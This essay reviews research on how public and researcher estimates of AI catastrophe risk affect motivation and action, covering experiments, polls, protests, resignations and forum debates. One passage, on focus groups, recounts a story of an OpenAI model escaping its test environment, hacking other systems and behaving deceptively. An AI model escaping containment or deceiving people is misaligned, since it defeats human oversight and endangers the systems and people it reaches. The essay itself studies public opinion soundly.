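*Extinction* could also be a weak theme because it makes people feel powerless. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that stories that motivate action need someone to rescue, and that human extinction leaves no survivors to root for and no role for the listener. If so, low perceived tractability would be the main problem. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether people thought they could do anything about each danger, so their results can't show whether the theme was weak because people felt powerless, were bored or didn't believe it.

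Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious suggest that disbelief is an obstacle to concern about catastrophe from AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script told the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Participants then found catastrophe much more plausible, and many were horrified.

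Engagious gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so this is weak evidence. It suggests that some people ignore a high P(doom) because they never believed the number, not because they have despaired. Participants in the first round also supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for regulation without raising anyone's P(doom).

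### Arguments and events that raise risk estimates

Several studies have tested whether arguments change people's estimates of AI risk, and the changes are usually small. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans gave their P(doom) before and after reading one of eleven arguments. About 65% didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but then argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their risk estimates. Some people evidently change their answers, or call an argument convincing, for reasons that have little to do with what they read.

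The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising P(doom). A reader suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. People's initial estimates had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%, so 5% was lower than many of them had thought. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a stated probability, and it suggests that people may move towards the number they hear. However, everyone who read the argument saw the same number, and the survey didn't measure action. AI Impacts also calls the survey small and scrappy.

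*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three larger experiments, with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, while others read about AI's present harms, its benefits or nothing. The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained greater than concern about extinction. This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, but it doesn't show where researchers and governments direct their effort. The first experiment also measured willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the published article analyses only beliefs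 about risk.

A much longer presentation seems to have had more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the Harvard audience's answers changed during an event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward.

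Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their median risk estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% if we use the midpoints. This makes the change look larger than it was, because a median can only jump from one band to another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same band. Newcomers moved the most. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. (Field similarly found that short readings on AI safety produced only a minor and inconclusive rise in concern among AI experts.)

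As the audience's risk estimates rose, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. But agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and the survey didn't measure what people intended to do.

The survey also asked for the probability of catastrophe if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A respondent could answer 95% and still believe that an international agreement would solve most of the problem. The rise in estimates may therefore mean that respondents saw more need for intervention but had not changed their view of how well it would work.

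The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Some of the change could come from answering the same question twice, or from wanting to agree with a speaker after listening to them for an hour. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study themselves. A simple improvement would be to randomly assign half the audience to give their estimates before the event and the other half afterwards. This would remove the effect of answering twice, but not the pressure to agree.

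### Warnings about jobs

Experiments on AI and employment are larger and more numerous than those on extinction. Losing a job to AI is a much smaller threat, and people can partly deal with it on their own. But these experiments are still relevant because they tested alarming forecasts about AI, and some measured political engagement.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no forecast. The forecasts barely changed support for policies such as retraining workers or a universal basic income.

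Together, the three forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing jobs to technology, but only the 2060 forecast had a statistically significant effect on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that forecast more credible than a claim that AI would transform work within two years. Similarly, if listeners think a very high P(doom) such as 95% is absurd, it might worry them less than 20% would.

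*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs, reports experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI would replace human labour trusted democracy less, and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments, than those who read that it would create new work.

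This looks like the discouraging effect that critics of doom-laden messages predict, but the experiments compared a bleak message with a cheerful one, so the cheerful message may have caused part of the gap by making people more willing to engage. The experiments also didn't test why engagement fell. People may have thought that job losses were inevitable, or they may have lost faith in politicians without becoming fatalistic about AI. According to the University of Vienna, where Raff and Fuchs work, Granulo thinks that communicators could change these beliefs by stressing that democratic choices can still shape AI's effect on work. That would be a message about tractability, which the experiments didn't test.

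*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger experiment with different results. Its 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. The pessimistic statement increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition about AI by about 3 points.

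In this experiment, optimistic and balanced messages discouraged people, as news of progress did in Hornsey and Fielding's climate research. The pessimistic statement also promised policies to protect workers. Offering this remedy along with the threat may help explain why Battiston and colleagues' results differ from those of Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, although the two teams also used different comparisons and measures of engagement.

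Most research on AI messages measures only what people say they intend to do, but Battiston and colleagues also checked whether they did it. Almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% of the sample went on to sign.

### Attitudes and behaviour

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether messages that change people's minds also make them act. If they do, researchers could measure only attitudes. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with a model. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

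The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

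With so few strategies to compare, these correlations are very imprecise, and the true ones could be substantial. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes it hard to tell why some worked better than others. The results are still a strong reason to measure behaviour directly.

One of the eight strategies tried to raise perceived tractability by giving people concrete evidence that individual actions produce measurable results. All eight increased signing, but at least three did better than this one. One helped people plan when and how they would act, and another led them through a series of small commitments. The most effective let the model combine all the strategies freely. If these results apply to AI risk, campaigners could get more signatures by asking people to do something specific than by arguing about whether success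 is likely.

The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who did. A high P(doom) might also affect groups differently. A figure of 95% might put off a sceptical stranger but move a worried engineer to act, or it might persuade the stranger and discourage the engineer. The average effect across the public could hide either pattern.

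None of the petitions concerned a catastrophe from AI, but the first experiment included one against the risk of nuclear war. The effects were fairly consistent across that experiment's eight petitions, so the threat of a catastrophe doesn't seem to stop people from signing. However, signing takes a minute or two, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to more demanding behaviour. Participants were also paid to talk to the model, and few people would talk to a campaigner for seven minutes without being paid.

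### The missing experiment on P(doom)

No published experiment appears to have told people different probabilities of AI catastrophe and then measured what they did. Some studies come close in one respect. AI Impacts recorded people's P(doom) before and after an argument, and Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* measured their concern before and after media coverage. Hackenburg and colleagues measured real behaviour but didn't vary the size of a risk.

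Researchers could run the missing experiment without deceiving anyone, because experts' estimates vary so much. Participants would read the same short account of how AI might cause a catastrophe. Each would then learn, truthfully, that some AI researchers put the probability at a particular figure, chosen at random from 5%, 20%, 60% and 95%. The COVID-19 experiment on infectiousness used a similar method. Afterwards, the researchers would tell everyone the full range of estimates.

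A second random assignment would vary what participants are told the estimate assumes. Half would read that it is the probability of catastrophe if governments and companies do nothing more to prevent one. The other half would read that it already accounts for the prevention work experts expect. If a 95% estimate discouraged only the second group, the discouragement would come from the implication that prevention will probably fail, and speakers could avoid much of the harm by explaining what their estimate assumes.

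The researchers would then ask each person to estimate the risk and how much further work would reduce it. They would also offer real choices, such as signing a petition, donating part of a bonus or enrolling in a free course on AI safety, and check again a month later. The table shows how they might interpret the effect of hearing 95% instead of 20%.

| Own estimate of the risk | Belief that more work would help | Action | Likely explanation |
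|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | People don't believe the figure |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | Fatalism, whether or not it is rational |
| Rises | Hardly changes | Falls | Distress or avoidance |
| Rises | Hardly changes | Rises | A greater threat motivates people |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | The greater threat outweighs the doubt |

The experiment would need to be large. If 3% of people sign a petition after hearing one figure and 4% after hearing another, researchers need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four probabilities with two meanings each would take eight groups, or more than 42,000 people. This is expensive but feasible, since the 63-country climate experiment had more participants. An easier action would require fewer people, and 1,400 per group would be enough to distinguish 30% from 35%.

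Researchers would still learn little about career choice from a sample of the general public, because hardly anyone in it would be considering safety research. A smaller experiment could recruit software engineers and science students who have already expressed interest in the field, and record who applies for a fellowship or a job in the following year. It could also show them the risk estimate several times during that year, which would be closer to how people ordinarily encounter a P(doom).

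## What people did as warnings about AI grew stronger

In September 2026, people inside the leading AI companies said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and much of the American public heard them. The public's response gives a rough idea of how people react outside a survey, though nobody controlled who heard the warnings or what else they heard. Most Americans told pollsters that AI posed a real risk of destroying humanity, but very few joined a protest. Some people who already worked on AI quit, and others changed what they worked on.

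### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. According to The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), he also urged AI workers not to underestimate self-improving superintelligence.

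Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem. His estimate is far below 95%, but the lack of a plan is evidence about how tractable the problem is, and may have discouraged some listeners more than the number did. An engineer could also see the lack of a plan as a reason to help, since the company presumably needs people who might find one.

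The public soon heard about a possible remedy too. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it.

The polling company Public First then surveyed 2,064 American adults for POLITICO between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

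These answers can't be converted precisely into P(doom), because one person might call a 5% risk moderate and another might call it small. But "almost certain" probably means about 90% or more, so about one American adult in six gave an answer roughly as bleak as a 95% estimate. That is a far larger share than among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. A person can think a disaster is almost certain and still preventable, so Landymore goes too far in describing the 17% as fatalistic.

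The September warnings probably didn't create most of this fear. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a late 2025 poll in which 53% already thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Concern also rose unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives may have heard fewer of the warnings, or believed President Trump, who dismissed them.

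### Support for a pause

In the POLITICO poll, 48% said that AI was already good enough and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of adults saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Some may have thought a pause would fail, while others may have wanted the benefits enough to accept the danger or preferred a milder policy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

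Milder policies were much more popular. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll shortly before the midterm elections in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

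Fear of extinction can't explain all of this support. Quinnipiac's respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Politics also affects support. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to say "almost certain" in the POLITICO poll, but 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

Some members of Congress also wanted stricter rules. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). It is hard to attribute such proposals to the September warnings, because Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a similar one a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit their most advanced models to a government testing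 programme.

### How many people protested

In February 2026, two campaign groups, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, led a march past AI companies' offices in London. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer drew only a few dozen people, but the February march was still far smaller than the biggest London marches for other causes. PauseAI UK (2026) calls the February march the largest protest yet to focus exclusively on the risks of AI.

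Many of the marchers had come over concerns other than extinction, and talked to Transformer's reporter about data centres, water use and companies copying artists' work. One illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". The head count therefore overstates how many people marched because of a high P(doom).

*AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports a similar march in March, and *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) covers a larger one in July. After Coxon's resignation, only about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). About as many gathered outside OpenAI's office in October, during a national walkout (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026).

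| Date in 2026 | City | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 28 February | London | About 300 |
| March | San Francisco | Nearly 200 |
| Saturday 11 July | San Francisco | Hundreds |
| Thursday 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen |
| Tuesday 20 October | San Francisco, one of many sites | About two dozen |

The two small protests are weak evidence that the September warnings put people off, because both took place on working days, and it is hard to gather a crowd on a Thursday morning. The October walkout took place across 50 American cities and college campuses. If two dozen people came to each site, about 1,200 took part, more than in any of the earlier marches. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner organizations, including a nurses' union and the Women's March, so the campaign had gained allies that few AI safety groups had a year before.

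Even 1,200 is tiny compared with the number of people who reported being afraid. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, and 63% of them is about 170 million. If one in ten thousand of those had protested, there would have been 17,000 protesters.

### Explanations for the gap

As Fiske argued about nuclear war, most people do little about any political issue, which explains part of the gap between fear of AI and action. At least four reasons might also explain inaction on AI in particular: people may think they can't make a difference, have more pressing concerns, not really believe what they tell pollsters, or not have had time to organize.

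A shortage of time is the easiest of these explanations to check. It might explain why September's warnings had so little visible effect by October, since Public First's interviewers started work five days after Coxon's announcement, too soon for anyone to have built a movement. But it can't explain three years of small protests, because more than 40% of both liberals and conservatives were already concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023.

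Polling provides direct evidence that other issues mattered more to voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. About 27% thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

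That leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and also listed AI as an important issue, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen listed AI. The difference could be due to rounding. Believing that AI would probably end humanity therefore had almost no connection with treating it as an important political issue, which is surprising if people meant what they said.

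Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers had the most experience of AI. Concern about jobs fits this explanation too. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks, which he could easily picture on the local highway.

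Low salience is not a complete explanation, though, because it may itself result from low perceived tractability. People asked for their top political issues might leave out a problem they think no politician can solve, and the poll would then show low salience.

The evidence on how deeply people hold these beliefs is mixed. In 2023, YouGov repeated a question about AI ending humanity after critics suggested that the original wording had led people towards alarming answers. The new version listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and the results were almost identical, so the concern was not just a product of the original wording.

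Yet small changes in what pollsters ask can greatly change the answers. In a late 2025 poll, 53% of adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. About half a year later, 27% of registered voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely. The polls covered different groups, and some people may think humanity could be destroyed without going extinct, but it still seems unlikely that so many people had a settled view. When Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. People can worry about AI when a pollster mentions it and still think of other dangers first.

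Perceived efficacy is the most important explanation here, but these polls provide the least evidence about it. A few clues suggest that it was low. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either major party was better at handling AI, so voters who feared AI had no obvious way to vote for safety. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) describes 18- to 34-year-olds as fatalistic about the technology, although distrust of politicians and employers might also explain their answers.

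The campaigners seem to think that people's doubts about whether action can work are a problem. People at the July march carried a banner reading "AI is not inevitable". In its press release about the London march, PauseAI (2026) quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 percent if companies build superintelligence. It then argued that a pause was more likely than readers might think, because the head of Google DeepMind had supported one in principle. PauseAI combined a threat with a reason to believe in the remedy, as health psychologists recommend.

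In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes being persuaded to join the July march by its specific demand, that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. Sloan says that a march against AI in general would not have been worth joining. The demand answers the objection that any company would lose too much by stopping alone. This is only one person's account, and people who stayed at home may have found the same demand unrealistic.

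Another participant in a San Francisco march was struck by how many people approved without joining in. The Real AI's *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* describes onlookers honking and cheering, and a nearby park where people far outnumbered the marchers. These onlookers might have thought marching was useless, or just been enjoying their Saturday. To tell which, a pollster would have to ask each person how large the risk is, whether action would reduce it, how much they care and what they have done.

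### "Death With Dignity"

People whose job is to prevent an AI catastrophe think about it every day, while members of the public can put a frightening estimate out of their minds. Those working on prevention were already arguing about how to live with very high estimates years before September 2026.

The best-known contribution is Yudkowsky's LessWrong post of 1 April 2022, *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with a little more dignity. Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, readers could treat it as a joke, and Yudkowsky played with that possibility at the end, but few people who knew his views thought he was joking about the odds of survival.

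He used "dignity" to mean improving humanity's log-odds of survival rather than calm acceptance. By this measure, any work that doubles the odds adds the same amount of dignity, even if it only raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02%. When the chance is that low, a researcher will almost certainly fail to save the world but can still succeed in improving the odds this year. The proposal replaces a goal that seems impossible with one that a person can make progress on, much as a pessimist might stay motivated by concentrating on the next paper.

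In practice, nobody can see such progress. A student who solves a problem or a campaigner who wins a vote knows it at once, but nobody could detect a change in humanity's chances from 0.01% to 0.02%. People who follow Yudkowsky's advice have to rely on their own or their colleagues' judgement about whether they have improved the odds at all. That may be enough for someone very confident in that judgement, but others may find the reward too abstract.

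Yudkowsky also tried to prevent a misuse of this idea. Desperate people are tempted by wild schemes, and he argued that a bad situation doesn't make a probably misguided scheme dignified. He was equally opposed to running through the streets shouting about doom. Both would be more likely to lower the odds of survival than to raise them.

### "Play to your outs"

A few days later Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He didn't dispute that the situation was dire, but objected that the idea of dying with dignity is demotivating because it suggests people who have stopped trying to win and are preparing for the end.

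In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the few cards that could still win them the game if drawn. The right strategy is to assume that one of them will come and play in a way that would then win, because the player loses anyway if none does. For AI, this means looking for situations in which humanity could still survive and working on whatever would help in them.

The earlier calculation for an uncertain pessimist supports this, since most of the expected gain came from the more hopeful case. Improving humanity's chances in that case is also the best way to raise them overall, so Ladish and Yudkowsky recommend similar work and disagree mainly about what people should tell themselves while doing it.

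The analogy is imperfect because a card player knows what is in the deck, while nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. That makes it easy to mistake a comforting fantasy for an out. Yudkowsky had warned in his post against planning as though some convenient but unlikely thing were true, because people who do this rarely stop at one such assumption. If a plan works only if AI progress slows, governments cooperate and a new technique succeeds, and each has an independent 20% chance, the chance of all three is less than 1%. Someone who relies on that plan may be ignoring better ones.

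Others in the discussion pointed out that anyone who can't stay motivated at very low odds of success can change their psychology, their beliefs or their goals.

Changing one's psychology means learning to work hard on something that will probably fail. Some people can do this, and Ladish's advice may help them, because it lets them keep both their goal and their estimate and focus on the cases where effort makes a difference. Yudkowsky proposed changing the goal.

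Changing one's beliefs is more dangerous. It makes sense to check a discouraging estimate, especially one from somebody else. But a person who lowers their estimate to feel better will then base decisions on it, and may choose work that helps only if the danger is small. They might also tell others that things are going better than they are.

### Distress and practical advice

Some readers said these posts had distressed them, so a very bleak message from a trusted person can hurt. Their reports don't show how often this happens, because readers who felt unaffected had less reason to comment. Distressed people also don't necessarily give up, as the research on nuclear war showed.

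In *Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes the danger from AI very seriously but advises most people to go on living a normal life. He says they should still save money, and have children if they want them. Above all, they should avoid choices that would ruin them if the catastrophe never came, such as running up debts they expect never to repay.

Mowshowitz reasons partly that anyone's estimate might be wrong, and a person who has bet everything on doom will be in serious trouble if the world survives. He also thinks that people with a normal life cope better and make better decisions. This matters for motivation because safety work can take decades. Someone who gives up sleep, friends and savings for two years of frantic work may well achieve less than someone who works reasonable hours for twenty.

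He treats how high the risk is and how to spend the week as separate questions, so readers can follow his advice without lowering their estimate. That may be a relief to people who felt that believing in a 95% risk obliged them to be miserable.

### MIRI's change of strategy

A very high estimate of the risk can also change what people work on. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its first two decades on technical research into making advanced AI safe. In 2020 it announced that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it reordered its priorities, putting policy first, public communication second and technical research third.

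MIRI gave two main reasons. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it had noticed that politicians and the public were much more willing to discuss the danger than before 2023. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most advanced systems, and Soares gives talks like the one at Harvard.

Both reasons concern tractability. MIRI's leaders moved to policy because they thought it offered a better chance than research. If they had merely become more pessimistic about research, they might have closed the organization instead. As in the example of the eleven companies, the same estimate made one kind of work look hopeless and another urgent.

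It is less clear that MIRI's change was right. MIRI judged its own research harshly, but other groups were pursuing different approaches, and some were more hopeful. Public opinion has moved towards MIRI's position since 2024, but so many other people were warning about AI that nobody can say how much MIRI contributed.

### What people in AI companies did

Coxon and Hubinger both said that AI might kill everyone, but Coxon left the industry and Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Stanciuc attributes the difference to an argument that many staff accept, that stopping alone would only give the lead to whichever company worries least. Coxon no longer thought this was a good enough reason to stay, while Hubinger apparently did.

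Coxon's and Hubinger's jobs may matter as much as their reasoning. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to something he considered dangerous. Hubinger works on making them safe, and if he left, less capable people might take over that work. The same P(doom) could therefore give Coxon a good reason to resign and Hubinger a good reason to stay. It would be a mistake to count Coxon among the people discouraged by a high estimate, because his resignation did a lot to publicize the danger.

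Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, lists nine more scientists who resigned from companies including OpenAI and Google and issued warnings. They raised questions about safety, transparency and commercial pressure, so not all of their reasons concerned extinction.

In November 2026, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped believing their companies could safely release the strongest models they had built. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. People who had seen the same alarming results seem to have disagreed about how tractable technical work was. Those who wanted training to stop still thought a decision by their employers could reduce the danger, so they had not become fatalists.

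The report can't show how common either view was, or whether the people who wanted to stop were doing anything about it. Staff can call for a halt while staying in their jobs, like the employees who signed the July statement on pacing AI development.

### The people missing from the sample

Many people now working on AI safety, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, have a very high P(doom) and work extremely hard. But this group excludes anyone who despaired and left, so the effort of those who remain doesn't show that a high P(doom) motivates people, or even that it doesn't discourage them.

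Suppose 1,000 people take up safety work, half of whom put the risk at 20% and half at 95%. Over the next five years, 100 of the first group quit, and so do 400 of the second. A researcher who then surveys the field will find 400 people with the lower estimate and 100 with the higher one, all still motivated. The researcher will see no connection between people's estimates and their motivation, even though those with the higher estimate were four times as likely to quit. The average estimate in the field will also have fallen from 57.5% to 35% without anyone changing their mind.

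Recruitment creates a bias in the other direction. People who put the risk at 1% rarely leave a good job to reduce it, so those who join the field start with higher estimates than those who don't. This may partly explain why the safety researchers in Field's survey took the risks so seriously, though working on safety may also have made them more worried.

Public resignations are an unrepresentative sample too. A person who quits to warn the world has a reason to announce it, and journalists have a reason to write about it. Someone who concludes that nothing can help will probably just take another job. The people most discouraged by a high risk estimate are therefore the least likely to appear in a survey of the field, a list of resignations or the comments under a post.

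Burnout is hard to trace for the same reason, and it has other causes. A researcher might leave after several years because of a 95% risk estimate, or because of long hours, short contracts or a project that went nowhere. When explaining the decision, they might mention the estimate because it sounds more principled than exhaustion, or leave it out to avoid alarming former colleagues.

A better study would follow a whole group over time. The organizers of an AI safety fellowship could ask every applicant, including those they reject, how large they think the risk is and how much they think further work would reduce it. Several years later, the organizers could find out what all of them were doing, counting those who had moved from research to campaigning as still working on safety. This wouldn't prove that the estimates affected what people did, because the estimates wouldn't be randomly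 assigned. But it would include the people who gave up, if the organizers made a serious effort to find them.

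## Arguments about stating high estimates honestly without discouraging action

Suppose a safety researcher believes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 95% and that some people who hear this figure will give up. Even if most listeners are unaffected, those who give up may include engineers who would have done useful work. The researcher could state the figure anyway, give a lower one, or present it in a way that does less harm.

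### The case for softening

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that talk of doom breeds resignation. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he worries that reasonable people will conclude that humanity is finished, and then see no reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments to rethink their nuclear weapons policies. He told the Harvard Gazette that "Why even bother?" is the logical response if people think the world is getting worse whatever anyone does.

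Pinker cites a 2013 survey of people in four English-speaking countries. Most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook is so bleak that people should concentrate on taking care of themselves and their loved ones. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) gives the full results, which are less discouraging. The majority was 52%, compared with 42% among those who thought this end less likely. But 79% of the pessimists agreed that we need to transform our way of life to create a better future, compared with 77% of the others. At least 31% of the pessimists must have agreed with both statements, so many people who wanted to look after their families had not given up on improving the world.

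The pattern is similar for human extinction. Among people who put the chance of extinction at 50% or more, 60% wanted to focus on themselves and those they love, compared with 44% of the rest, but the two groups were about equally likely to want a transformation (77% and 78%). The survey didn't measure action, so it can't show whether the pessimists did less.

*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* argues that worry about the end of the world might be what leads people to fly less, donate or vote differently. Its author reports entering the field mainly out of fear about the future. This is only one case, and people whom fear had driven away would not be writing about existential risk.

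Pinker's advice on discussing danger doesn't require anyone to hide or change a risk estimate they believe. He recommends treating the dangers he takes seriously, such as nuclear war, as unsolved problems and pointing to progress, including an 85% cut in nuclear arsenals. He thinks the danger from AI is largely imaginary, but he accepts that people's emotions are irrelevant if a risk is real.

Speakers can also choose which audiences to share their estimates with. Pinker quotes an environmental communicator who objects to scientists telling second graders that the planet is ruined. A researcher can leave P(doom) out of a talk to children that young without misleading anyone who has a decision to make.

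### What a softened figure costs

If a researcher who puts the risk at 95% tells everyone it is 50%, some listeners will make worse decisions. An official might accept voluntary safety tests at 50% but insist on a treaty at 95%. An engineer who hears 50% might choose a project that would help only if the problem is fairly easy.

If people learn that pessimists round down their risk estimates to protect morale, honest estimates also become harder to believe. A listener who hears 50% can't tell whether the speaker believes 50% or 95%, and someone who really believes 50% has no way to make that clear. Listeners can learn little about AI from a number chosen for how it might motivate them.

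Defenders of Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post similarly argued that someone who adopts a hopeful belief because it is motivating has a reason to avoid evidence against it. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues also objected to holding high estimates to a stricter standard than low ones, since both are claims about the world. That objection seems right, but an extreme estimate in either direction needs reasons, and some readers complained that they had heard the dire conclusion without enough of the reasoning.

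Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that softening warnings about AI doesn't even work as a tactic. His example is SB 1047, a failed California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He thinks politicians saw the bill as ordinary interference in a growing industry, partly because people who expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares admits the episode fits both views.

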